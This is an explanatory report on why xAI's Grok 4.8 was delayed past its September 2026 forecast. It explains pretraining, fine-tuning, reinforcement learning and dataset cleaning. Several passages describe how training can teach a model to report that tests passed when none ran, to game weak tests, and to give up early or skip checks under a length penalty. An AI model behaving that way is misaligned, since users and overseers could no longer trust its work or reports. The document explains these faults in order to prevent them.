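# Musk's explanation of the Grok 4.8 delay: cleaning fine-tuning data and a "positive feedback loop" in training

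## What is Grok 4.8, and what stages does such a model go through?

Grok is a family of large language models (programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece) from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded. Grok 4.8 is the next model in the family. On September 14, 2026, Musk announced that it would have 2.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and would finish training that week, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. By early December, xAI had not released it. In November, Musk attributed the delay to a rewrite of the company's software and a long clean-up of one of its training datasets, and said that training was now in a "positive feedback loop".

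### The company, Cursor and Grok Bot

xAI has had several names in one year. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed it in February 2026. The combined company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June, and in July the AI unit took the name SpaceXAI, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) recounts. Then on October 4 Musk posted that he would rename it SpaceXSI, after President Trump pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) has the details). The company's own website now carries the newest name, while many outside writers have kept to xAI.

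Cursor is a program in which software developers write code with the help of AI models. It sold access to other companies' models long before it developed its own, according to The Batch's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in June, according to SiliconANGLE, and it became part of the AI unit on August 14 (SpaceXSI, 2026). Cursor matters to Grok largely because of its data. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first Grok that xAI trained with Cursor. The training material included trillions of tokens (words or word fragments) from Cursor that recorded how developers and AI agents work on code.

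An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. Grok Bot, a joint product of xAI and Cursor, provides such agents, marketed as "AI teammates". According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), the agents share a cloud computer, sign in to a customer's apps and keep working while the customer is away. The service opened to paying subscribers as a beta, or trial version, on August 11, and version 1.0 followed on November 2. xAI also chose to have the first outside users try Grok 4.8 in Grok Bot.

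### From raw text to a released model

Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a function that averages a list of numbers. The function crashes when the list is empty because it divides the total by the list's length, which is zero. If the model handles this request well, each stage of its training has included the problem in a different form.

The first and usually longest stage is pretraining. It starts with a very large collection of text and code and a model whose parameters are random. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then shifts the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next would have been more probable. This reduces a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident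 mistakes receive the largest penalties. The software repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

At this stage, the averaging bug is only raw text. The collection might contain the faulty function in one code repository, a corrected version in another, and a forum thread where somebody complains about a division by zero. Nobody labels which version is right. Training on this text produces a base model, which can plausibly continue any of it, including the faulty function. If the developer sent the request to a base model, it might produce a fix, or it might produce more complaints of the same kind, since forum threads often continue that way.

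xAI described what follows when it released Grok 4.6 in August. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), the company lists a "supplemental training run" ahead of the later stages, longer than the one for Grok 4.5. It used selected engineering data and model-written material on reasoning and advanced technical concepts. A run like this seems best understood as an extension of pretraining on choicer text.

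Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It trains the base model on a much smaller collection of example requests, each paired with an example answer. Much as in pretraining, the model predicts the example answer token by token and is penalized for each miss. In this data, the averaging bug appears as a request for a fix, followed by a worked solution that opens the file, finds the division, adds a check for an empty list, runs the tests and reports the change. For agents, an example like this is a trajectory, the full record of steps taken on a task. Because the model tends to do what the examples do, they also settle matters of taste and policy, such as whether the repaired function should return zero for an empty list or stop with a clear error message.

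For Grok 4.6, xAI had the previous model, Grok 4.5, write these trajectories from scratch, then used models to automatically filter out the bad ones. This stage produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, that responds to requests as the examples do and has also picked up their faults. If some example answers contain claims that tests passed when nobody ran them, the model learns to make such claims too, so the quality of this fairly small dataset matters a lot.

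Reinforcement learning (RL) then starts from the SFT checkpoint. It needs tasks and a way of scoring attempts, but no example answers. The model might try to repair the averaging function eight times, and a program would run tests on each result. If three attempts pass and score 1, and five fail and score 0, the average score is 0.375. In one common method, the training software makes the steps in the passing attempts more probable because they scored 0.625 above the average, and the steps in the failing attempts less probable because they scored 0.375 below it. After many thousands of tasks, the model's behavior depends more on what has worked and less on the SFT examples.

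When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. Tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible, and they become less useful as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports this problem and says the company had to design many of its tasks so that even the leading models failed at them. Its engineers specified a problem and a way to verify solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment in which the model would practise. RL is also only as good as its scoring. If the tests for the averaging function tried only an empty list, a function that always returned zero would earn full marks.

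Evaluation scores a checkpoint's answers to a set of test questions without changing the model. Developers evaluate checkpoints throughout training to see whether a run is going well, and again at the end to compare the model with others. A fair evaluation for the averaging bug would test the model on similar faults in code it had never seen. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, up from 56 for Grok 4.5.

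In a limited beta, a restricted group of users tries one or more candidate versions on real projects, which are messier than test sets. The developer's averaging function may have no tests, for example, or other code may rely on the crash. Users report such failures, and the company can use the reports to adjust the model or choose between candidates. Public release comes last, when the company settles on a version and gives it a name, a price and documentation. Grok 4.6 reached public release on August 12, at $2 per million tokens a customer sends and $6 per million the model produces.

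### Why the order matters

All the training stages alter the same parameters, and each begins with the numbers that the previous one left behind. In outline:

random parameters → pretraining → base model → SFT → SFT checkpoint → RL → finished model

How much a fault delays the schedule depends on where it entered as well as on when somebody noticed it. A fault in the RL scoring sends the developer back to the SFT checkpoint, or to some point partway through the RL run. A fault in the fine-tuning examples sends the developer back to the base model to repeat SFT and then RL, because the earlier RL run adjusted a checkpoint that the developer has now thrown away. A serious fault in pretraining could mean repeating all three stages.

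Instead of starting again, a developer can sometimes fine-tune a late checkpoint a little more, or change the RL scoring to penalise the bad habit. But RL works poorly on some faults because it can only strengthen behaviour that appears in at least some of the model's attempts. If the examples have taught the model never to run the tests, few of its attempts will include that step.

Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for September 12, then said it needed a few more days, and xAI released it on September 21. IT之家 reported that the reason may have been too heavy a penalty on long responses during RL, the last training stage, which led the model to give up on hard tasks too early and check its work carelessly.

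In the other case, Cursor found that an old copy of its own code had accidentally been included in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's in-house coding test. Cursor could not say how large the advantage was. It left the CursorBench result out of its announcement and removed the data for future models, but did not retrain Grok 4.5. Not retraining was reasonable when the damage was to one test score, but it would be much harder to defend if the bad data had made the model worse at its work.

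### Version numbers and base models

A Grok release's version number is a poor guide to how much of this sequence xAI has gone through. xAI said Grok 4.6 "builds on" Grok 4.5, with a longer supplemental run and new SFT and RL stages. This suggests that the two share a base model, though the company did not say so outright. Grok 4.7 was also an increase of only 0.1, but it "uses a new, larger base model", according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), and had a longer RL run on harder tasks.

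Grok 4.8 is probably the second kind. On November 10, Musk said that it had entered RL after pretraining and called it a major departure from Grok 4.7, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). A model with its own pretraining run has a new base model. This matters for judging the delay because a new base model has to go through every later stage from the beginning, whereas an update to an old one can reuse much of the existing work.

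### Where Grok 4.8 stood in early December 2026

As of December 6, 2026, xAI had not released Grok 4.8 to the public. *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026), relaying the website TestingCatalog, reported that day that Grok 4.7 was still the newest text model in xAI's developer release notes. xAI had not published a price or a model ID, the name developers use to call a model from their own software. Neither xAI nor independent testers had published benchmark results.

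The model appears to have reached the beta stage. Several variants were running under the 4.8 name, and it was unclear which xAI would release widely. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, had reported much the same on November 29, with the variants being tested through Grok Bot. Both accounts are second-hand, so the number and nature of the variants remain uncertain. It is more certain that xAI has not released the model publicly, because a launch would have left a public model ID and price.

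A rumour pointed to December 9, based on a teaser image on X with a large, pale "9" in one corner. The person who posted the image read the "9" as a date. xAI had not confirmed the date, and Schock found no independent source for it.

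## What did Musk say about Grok 4.8, and when?

Musk made two main announcements about Grok 4.8's training. In mid-September he said the model would finish training within the week and then start RL. On November 10 he said it had entered RL and explained why development had taken longer. News reports paraphrase most of what he said, some of them in translation, so few of his exact words are available.

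### The September forecast

IT之家 reported the first announcement at 10:21 a.m. Beijing time on September 14. Musk had written on X, his social network, that the model had 2.5 trillion parameters and that xAI was training it with a new software stack in C++, a programming language that gives close control over the hardware. He said the model would finish training that week and start RL. It was still the evening of September 13 in the United States, so an American report could correctly give that date for the post.

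"Training" here presumably means pretraining, since RL is also a form of training. The forecast, as IT之家 reports it, doesn't mention SFT, although the fine-tuning data later turned out to need a lot of work. It also gives no release date. Musk forecast in September when a training stage would end, so the first date Grok 4.8 missed was the end of that stage.

On September 14, Musk said more about the model's quality in replies to other users, collected in IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). He said Grok 4.7, then a week from release, was roughly level with rival Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not with the newer Opus 5.1, and still needed fixes to its multimodal performance (how it handles material other than text, such as images). Grok 4.8, he said, would be a clear improvement. When one user asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to artificial general intelligence, a system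 with the full range of human intellectual abilities, Musk answered that this would be Grok 5.

The week of the forecast ended on September 20. That day, a Malayalam-language report by the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) listed Grok 4.8 among the major releases Musk was pushing forward, days after he had backed Anthropic's call to slow AI development. Deutscher (2026) reported in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that xAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21. On Musk's schedule, Grok 4.8 would have finished pretraining before Grok 4.7 was released.

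### A remark in October

In early October, Musk said that most requests to Grok Bot were simple, and that an especially fast variant of Grok 4.8 was the model for them. Schock relays this from TestingCatalog in German reported speech, which leaves unclear whether the variant was already answering requests or would do so later.

The second reading fits later events better. If a variant of Grok 4.8 was already serving customers in early October, xAI had deployed it about five weeks before Musk announced that the model had entered RL. A company could deploy an early checkpoint, but that would be an odd choice for a product that carries out tasks in customers' own accounts. Either way, the remark suggests that Musk already had more than one version of Grok 4.8 in mind, which matches later reports of several variants in testing.

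### The statements of November 10

EconoTimes gives the fullest account of what Musk said on November 10, paraphrasing him throughout. His comparison of Grok 4.8 with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newer model, comes from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). In the table, JAX is a Google library for the heavy numerical work of training models, and SGLang is an open-source program for running trained models.

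| Subject | What Musk said | Details missing from the account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage of training | Grok 4.8 had entered RL after pretraining | The date on which RL began |
| Software | xAI had replaced JAX and SGLang with C and C++ systems for RL and inference; the rewrite was one reason development took longer | How much time the rewrite added |
| Fine-tuning data | xAI had made extensive revisions to the SFT dataset | The size of the dataset, the share that changed, the faults found |
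| Evaluations | Scores were improving during RL | Which tests, and the scores themselves |
| Change from Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.8 was a major departure | In what respects |
| Quality so far | The model's current state did not impress him | What fell short |
| Access | Limited access for Grok Bot users would begin later that week | The number of users, and a date for general release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.8 was "not as good" | On which tasks |

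Scores normally rise during RL if the run is working. Without the figures, an outsider can infer from the remark about evaluations only that the run had not obviously gone wrong. The two unflattering remarks are stronger evidence, because Musk had little to gain by criticizing his own product shortly before customers tried it.

Musk answered "Not as good" to a question about Opus 5.5, which he also called "a masterpiece". The answer has no verb, so it could describe the half-trained model of November 10 or the model that xAI would eventually release. IBTimes UK takes it as a forecast that the finished Grok 4.8 will be worse than Opus 5.5. If that is right, his remarks from the two months put Grok 4.8 between Opus 5.0, the level he had claimed for Grok 4.7, and Opus 5.5. This is Musk's own estimate, and he cited no test results for it in either report.

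### Did he blame the data?

According to EconoTimes, Musk called the software rewrite "one reason" for the longer development, which implies that there were others. EconoTimes reports in the next sentence that xAI had also revised the fine-tuning data, but does not explicitly call this a reason. It is natural to read the revision as a second cause, since extensive changes to a dataset take time and reinforcement learning cannot properly start until supervised fine-tuning is finished. That link is still an inference from EconoTimes' paraphrase, which does not rank one cause above the other.

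"Cleaning" also implies slightly more than this account supports, because it means finding bad examples and removing or repairing them. "Extensive revisions" could include that, but could equally mean that xAI added new kinds of examples, or had a stronger model rewrite the old ones, without having found anything badly wrong.

The "positive feedback loop" remark is even less well documented. EconoTimes does not mention it, and its date, its full wording and the question it answered are unconfirmed. The closest dated statement is the one about evaluation scores improving during RL. Musk may have been describing the same trend more excitedly, or he may have meant something different in another post. Until the original is found, even the attribution to him is provisional, and the phrase is weaker evidence about the training run than anything in the table.

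### Fifty-seven days

Musk's announcements on September 14 and November 10 were 57 days apart, or 58 if the first post is dated in American time. The schedule probably slipped by less than that. Musk had given himself until about September 20 to finish pretraining and start RL, so if RL began on the day he announced it, it was about 51 days late. It must have begun somewhat earlier, because by November 10 it had run long enough for xAI to see scores improve, but how much earlier is unknown.

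It is also unclear which stage took longer than planned, because Musk did not say in November when pretraining had ended. It may have ended on schedule in September, in which case xAI spent up to seven weeks on the fine-tuning data, SFT itself and getting the new RL software to work. Or pretraining may have overrun, in which case the causes Musk named would explain less of the delay.

In September Musk presented the new C++ stack as a selling point, and his description suggests it was already running the pretraining. By November he was citing the rewrite as a reason for the delay, and EconoTimes ties it to RL and inference. These may be different parts of one project, with the pretraining software ready first and the rest still unfinished when it was needed. That would explain why Musk expected in September that RL would start within days but still cited the rewrite two months later, though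 neither report confirms it.

### Did the limited access begin?

It probably did. November 10 was a Tuesday, so "later this week" meant by November 15. Grok Bot's paying subscribers were already a restricted group, and at the August launch SpaceXAI had put enterprise customers on a waiting list. According to Schock, Musk spoke in mid-November of a "soft rollout" to only some of these users, followed by another one to two weeks of polishing. This may be a fuller version of the November 10 announcement or a separate post a few days later.

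Big Hat Group reported a beta test on November 29, relying on AI Shift News and The Grid Finance. The test therefore seems to have started within 19 days of Musk's announcement, but it is unconfirmed whether it started in the promised week.

The polishing took longer than the two weeks Musk had said it would. Counting from November 15, it should have ended by November 29, but the model was still unreleased a week later.

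## How does the delay compare with the releases of Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7?

xAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, Grok 4.6 35 days later, and Grok 4.7 40 days after that. Grok 4.8 has broken this rhythm. By November 10, when Musk explained the delay, 50 days had passed since Grok 4.7, and by December 6 it was 76. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Grok 4.6 almost certainly reused Grok 4.5's base model, which spares a developer the longest stage of training. The two releases with new base models, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, came 75 days apart.

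| | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date promised | June 8–15 (two to three weeks from May 25) | Forecast on the August 4 earnings call; exact date unconfirmed | September 12 |
| Date released | July 8 | August 12 | September 21 |
| Slip | 23–30 days | None known | 9 days |
| Base model | New | Grok 4.5's, very probably | New and larger |
| Parameters | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion (inferred) | 2.1 trillion |
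| Main changes in training | Trillions of tokens of developer data from Cursor | Longer supplemental run; SFT examples rewritten by Grok 4.5; new RL stage | Longer RL run on harder tasks, many of them taking hours |
| Reason given for the slip | None in the launch coverage | – | Too heavy a penalty on long answers in RL |

xAI's own announcements confirm the release dates of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7. For Grok 4.5, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, published its results on July 8, the day of the launch. The promised dates and the parameter counts go back to Musk, and xAI's announcements of Grok 4.6 and 4.7 give no sizes at all.

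### Grok 4.5: three to four weeks late

On May 25, Musk reportedly promised the model in two to three weeks, or by June 15 at the latest. A private beta reportedly began on June 28, about two weeks after that deadline, and the public release followed ten days later.

Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium* reports that, before the launch, Musk confirmed xAI had finished training a model it then called V9-Medium. Fine-tuning was under way and RL would start within days. V9-Medium was very likely the working name for Grok 4.5. It had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model then serving Grok's users, and xAI had trained it on a lot of Cursor data. Artificial Analysis, citing Musk, gives the same size and ratio for Grok 4.5.

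Aixploria's account fits the promise of May 25 and probably dates from about the same time. If so, Musk expected the rest of fine-tuning, all of RL and the release to take at most three weeks, but they took about 44 days.

Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the launch, includes no explanation from Musk for this slip. It does note that xAI trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity it leases to Anthropic and Google, and that as its own needs grow, xAI might have to choose between training its models and earning rent. Moon reports that the training used tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nothing public indicates that leasing delayed Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.8, and Musk has not named it as a cause, but an outsider can't rule it out.

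### Which base model did Grok 4.6 use?

In July, Musk reportedly used the name Grok 4.6 for a model with 2 trillion parameters. If that was the model released in August, xAI brought out three new base models in a row, five or six weeks apart, and Grok 4.8 looks very slow by comparison.

But the launch material suggests that Grok 4.6 used the same base model as Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI lists more training and an improved optimizer (the procedure that sets how far each parameter shifts) among the changes from Grok 4.5, but no new base model. The company would probably have mentioned one, since its September account of Grok 4.7's training began with that model's new base. SiliconANGLE also read the August announcement this way, reporting that the engineers had spent more time training "the former model".

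The reported sizes also suggest that Grok 4.6 was as large as Grok 4.5. In early September, Daily News' *Elon Musk Announces Grok 4.7 Launch with 2.1 Trillion Parameters* reported that Grok 4.7's 2.1 trillion parameters were 40% more than Grok 4.6 had. That puts Grok 4.6 at 1.5 trillion, the size of Grok 4.5. If Grok 4.6 had been the 2-trillion model, Grok 4.7 would have been only 5% larger. Daily News is a small aggregator and a weak source by itself, but its figure is consistent with xAI's description of Grok 4.7's base as larger than Grok 4.6's.

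So Grok 4.6 very probably used the 1.5-trillion base, and the 2-trillion model of July (more exactly, 2.1 trillion) became Grok 4.7. xAI seems to have given the name Grok 4.6 to an improved version of its existing model and renumbered the larger one 4.7. Daily News' *Elon Musk Announces Upcoming Releases of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7* is consistent with this, since the expected improvements it reported for Grok 4.6 were in SFT and RL.

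All three models cost the same per token although one of them is 40% larger, so price doesn't indicate their relative size. According to handyai's *Model Drop*, Grok 4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token. The cost of running such a model depends mostly on how many parameters are active at a time. CometAPI, a company that resells access to AI models, noted before the launch that xAI had not disclosed this number for Grok 4.7.

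### The penalty that held up Grok 4.7

Grok 4.7 missed more than one date. In mid-August, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026), Musk said it should arrive in three to four weeks (about September 2 to 10), after extra training on a large store of SpaceX data, and would "exceed all current models". On September 2 he started a ten-day countdown, which set the release for September 12. 鞭牛士Bianews' *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026) reported the postponement at 1:53 a.m. New York time on September 12, so Musk announced it either the evening before or early that morning.

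The model was giving up early on hard tasks and checking its work carelessly. Both 鞭牛士Bianews and IT之家 report the heavy penalty on long responses only as a possible cause, so that explanation was xAI's working diagnosis at the time.

Long answers cost money and keep users waiting, so developers often subtract something from an attempt's score for each token it uses. In a simple version, an attempt that uses *L* thousand tokens scores

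1 − λ*L* if it passes, and −λ*L* if it fails,

where λ (lambda) sets how heavy the penalty is. An approach that passes with probability *p* then earns *p* − λ*L* on average. Extra work raises the average score only if it improves the chance of passing by more than λ times the extra thousands of tokens.

Suppose the task is hard because nobody knows why the averaging function gives a wrong result for a single customer. The model can approach it in three ways. The chances and lengths here are invented, and the last three columns give the average score under a light, medium and heavy penalty.

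| Approach | Chance of passing | Tokens | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and stop | 4% | 2,000 | 0.036 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Work the problem through | 40% | 20,000 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Work it through, then check | 48% | 30,000 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.42 |

With the light penalty, the careful approach scores highest on average, so RL makes it more common. With the medium penalty, checking lowers the average score, because it uses another 10,000 tokens, which deducts 0.10 points, and raises the chance of passing by only 0.08. The model still works the problem through but learns to skip the check. With the heavy penalty, a quick guess scores higher on average than working the problem through, even though the guess is wrong 96% of the time. A single badly chosen penalty can therefore produce both of the faults Musk described, on different tasks.

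The heavy penalty barely affects easy tasks. If the model can fix the empty-list bug in 2,000 tokens with a 95% chance of passing, its expected reward is still 0.89. Average results during training could therefore look good while the model was getting worse at the hardest work, which may be why xAI found the fault so close to the release date.

A length penalty does the most harm on the hardest tasks. Without one, the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. With one, the failed attempts get different scores, but only because their lengths differ. If eight attempts fail under the heavy penalty, four after 2,000 tokens and four after 20,000, the short ones score −0.06 and the long ones −0.60, for an average of −0.33. Training then makes the short failures more probable, because they scored 0.27 above the average, and the long failures less probable, because they scored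 0.27 below it. The model learns to fail quickly at tasks it might have solved later in training if it had kept trying. A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty only to attempts that pass, or by choosing a much smaller λ. xAI hasn't said how its penalty worked or what it changed.

The finished model does look as if xAI had relaxed its penalty. SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as working longer on difficult tasks and checking its own work more carefully, the opposite of the two faults. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as many output tokens as Grok 4.6, although Musk had still expected in early September that it would be more token-efficient, according to Daily News. At the same default effort setting, it cost 47% more per task, with the price per token unchanged. This doesn't prove that xAI relaxed the penalty,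 because a longer RL run on tasks that take many hours would also teach a model to write more.

The repair took only nine days because the fault was in RL, which let xAI keep both the base model and the SFT work. After changes to the fine-tuning data, which Musk mentioned in November, xAI can keep only the base model.

### Scores for the three models

Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, placing fourth and 16 points above Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5's score had risen to 56 by August, when Grok 4.6 scored 61.

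Scores from the autumn aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the index changed. On September 4, Artificial Analysis replaced a science test on which the best models had nearly reached the top score with harder office and document work, and on October 27 it released a fifth version of the index with more private tests. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* now gives the unchanged model 31 points, down from 61, because the test is much harder.

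xAI put the index first when it launched Grok 4.6 but left it out of the Grok 4.7 announcement. Grok 4.7 does have an independent result on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company behind the index. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports 47% accuracy and a 29% hallucination rate. Grok 4.5 had 52% and 54%. The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on the questions it fails to get right. Grok 4.5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 26% of all questions (54% of the remaining 48%) and Grok 4.7 to about 15%. Grok 4.7's slightly lower accuracy means that it either knew less or was less willing to try.

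The coding test DeepSWE v1.1 appears in both of xAI's announcements, so all three models can be compared at the same effort setting. Grok 4.5 scored 54%, Grok 4.6 about 66% and Grok 4.7 71%. The larger gain came with Grok 4.6, which kept the old base model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of long command-line tasks, Grok 4.7 nearly doubled Grok 4.6's score, from 20.3% to 38.0%, though at a higher effort setting. A new base model evidently doesn't guarantee a larger gain than better fine-tuning and RL on an old one, at least in its first release.

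Grok 4.7 did not exceed all current models, although Musk had predicted in August that it would. In xAI's own table, it trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by about 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. When Artificial Analysis published the new index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google the sixth.

### A new model every month?

In June, Musk reportedly promised a new model trained from scratch every month. "From scratch" has to mean a new base model, since a model that starts from an existing one skips pretraining. At that rate, xAI should have released four more new base models between Grok 4.5 on July 8 and November 10, but it had released only one, Grok 4.7.

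| Interval | Days | New base model at the end of it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 | 35 | No |
| Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 | 40 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 to November 10 | 50 | Grok 4.8 in RL, unreleased |
| Grok 4.7 to December 6 | 76 | Grok 4.8 in testing, unreleased |

On a reading more favorable to Musk, he may have meant how often xAI would train models, not how often it would release them. The base of Grok 4.5 seems to have been ready around May 25, the base of Grok 4.7 some time in the summer, and the base of Grok 4.8 around September 20, if his forecast held. That makes three base models in about four months, or a new one every two months, which is fast but only half the promised pace.

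These dates also show that xAI works on several models at once. Grok 4.8 was close to the end of pretraining while xAI was still fixing Grok 4.7. The 40 days between the releases of Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 therefore don't measure how long Grok 4.7 took to make, and the launch of one model can hide problems with another for weeks.

xAI released Grok 4.6 over the summer, before the larger base was ready. Without it, customers would have gone 75 days without a new flagship model, from Grok 4.5 on July 8 to Grok 4.7 on September 21. xAI released nothing comparable in the autumn. It could presumably have given Grok 4.7's base another round of fine-tuning and RL and released the result, but it didn't, so customers had no new flagship model while they waited for Grok 4.8. Measured against the previous 75-day gap between new base models, Grok 4.8 was not behind until the first week of December.

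Grok 4.8 was also a more difficult release than the others. Grok 4.7 had a new base model too, but it was presumably trained with the older software, since Musk introduced the C++ software as new with Grok 4.8. That makes Grok 4.8 the first of the four known to combine a new base model with new training software. Its size does less to explain the delay. At 2.5 trillion parameters, it is 19% larger than Grok 4.7, while the previous increase was 40% and Grok 4.5 tripled the size of its predecessor.

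xAI had also worked extensively on the fine-tuning data for Grok 4.6. It had Grok 4.5 rewrite the SFT examples, and Grok 4.6 still came out 35 days after Grok 4.5. xAI may have begun that work before July 8, when it already had Grok 4.5 in-house. Even so, this suggests that a company can replace much of its fine-tuning data in weeks when a model does the writing and filtering.

The closest precedent for the Grok 4.8 delay is the period between Grok 4.5's pretraining and its public release. For both models, Musk said that pretraining was finished or almost finished and that RL would start within days. Grok 4.5 reached the public about 44 days after that forecast. Fifty-one days after the Grok 4.8 forecast, Musk announced that the model was in RL, and by December 6, 77 days had passed. The new base and software make a long wait unsurprising, but Musk knew about both in September, when he predicted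 that RL would begin that week.

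## Why would cleaning fine-tuning data hold up a release?

A developer that changes its fine-tuning examples has to repeat SFT and the RL that follows. But most fine-tuning data doesn't depend on the base model, so a company can prepare it during pretraining. A clean-up delays the release only if it starts late, outlasts pretraining, or begins after a first round of fine-tuning has exposed the faults. Musk's November remark that xAI had extensively revised the dataset is consistent with any of these cases.

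### How a model learns from a bad example

SFT uses the same −log *p* penalty as pretraining, added up over the example answer. For a request *x* and an answer with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, the total penalty, or loss, is

*L* = −log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) − … − log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, … *y*ₙ₋₁)

The model estimates each *p* from the request and the answer up to that point.

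The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so training makes a false report of passing tests more probable, just as it does a true one. The false report can have the larger effect, because the increase in each token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with *p* = 0.05 gets 9.5 times the increase of one with *p* = 0.9. If the base model gives a low probability to reports of tests that never ran, the first few such examples change it a lot.

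How often will the finished checkpoint skip the tests? Suppose a share *q* of the examples skip them, nothing in the requests tells these examples apart, and the model skips them with probability *p*. The average loss on that choice is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. With enough training, the model skips the tests about as often as its examples do. A fault rate of 5% may sound tolerable, but faults cluster. If half of the examples involving spreadsheets skip the checks, the model will learn to skip them on about half of its spreadsheet tasks.

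Padded answers do damage out of proportion to their number, because the loss is summed over tokens and long answers contain more of them. If 5% of the answers are ten times the normal length, they contain about 34% of all answer tokens. A developer can reduce the effect by averaging the loss within each example before combining examples.

Small formatting faults in fine-tuning data can cause serious problems for an agent, which uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format. One missing bracket can make the receiving program reject a command, and a model trained on examples with that error learns it as readily as it learns the command itself.

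### How developers clean a dataset

Removing duplicates takes little compute, so developers usually do it early. Otherwise, an answer that appears 500 times in the data would count 500 times in the loss. A program finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of every example. To find near copies, it can split each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divide the number of runs two texts share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. If two repairs of the averaging function share 80 of their 100 distinct runs, their similarity is 0.8, and a developer with a threshold of 0.7 would keep only one.

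Some answers can then be checked automatically. For code, the developer runs the repaired function against tests. For a math problem, a program compares the result with a known solution. If there isn't one, the program has a model solve the problem ten times and keeps the answer only if most attempts agree. Wrong answers can still pass, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of and the model can make the same mistake in most of its attempts.

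A program can't check a legal memo or a status report by running it, so a second model scores these against written criteria. This is fast, but models used as judges tend to favor long, confident answers, so padding that should be removed can get through.

People are better at noticing such things, but much slower. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), xAI's human data team includes hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science. At ten minutes per example, 300 experts would need nearly 14 weeks to review a million examples, but under two days to review a 2% sample. Developers therefore mostly use people to check the filters and settle doubtful cases.

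When an example has a useful request but a bad answer, the developer can have a person or a stronger model rewrite the answer instead of deleting the example. The new answer then has to pass the same checks.

Developers also remove test questions, which may have good answers but make evaluations unreliable. A program searches for long runs of words that also appear in known tests, though it can easily miss a paraphrase or a translation. Cursor's accident with Grok 4.5 would have been even harder to catch this way, because the data contained Cursor's own code and not necessarily any test questions. SpaceXAI chose the coding test DeepSWE because it resists this kind of contamination, according to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

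### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them bad. Its filter removes 80% of the bad examples and 2% of the good ones. The company then runs a second filter with the same error rates.

| | Good | Bad | Total | Share bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original dataset | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| After one filter | 931,000 | 10,000 | 941,000 | 1.1% |
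| After another filter, with different blind spots | 912,380 | 2,000 | 914,380 | 0.2% |
| After another filter, with the same blind spots | 912,380 | 10,000 | 922,380 | 1.1% |

One pass removes most of the bad examples but also 19,000 good ones, which make up almost a third of everything it deletes. A second pass helps only if it catches faults the first one missed. If both filters miss the same faults, the company loses more good examples and the share of bad ones rises from 1.06% to 1.08%. This can easily happen when one model does all the scoring.

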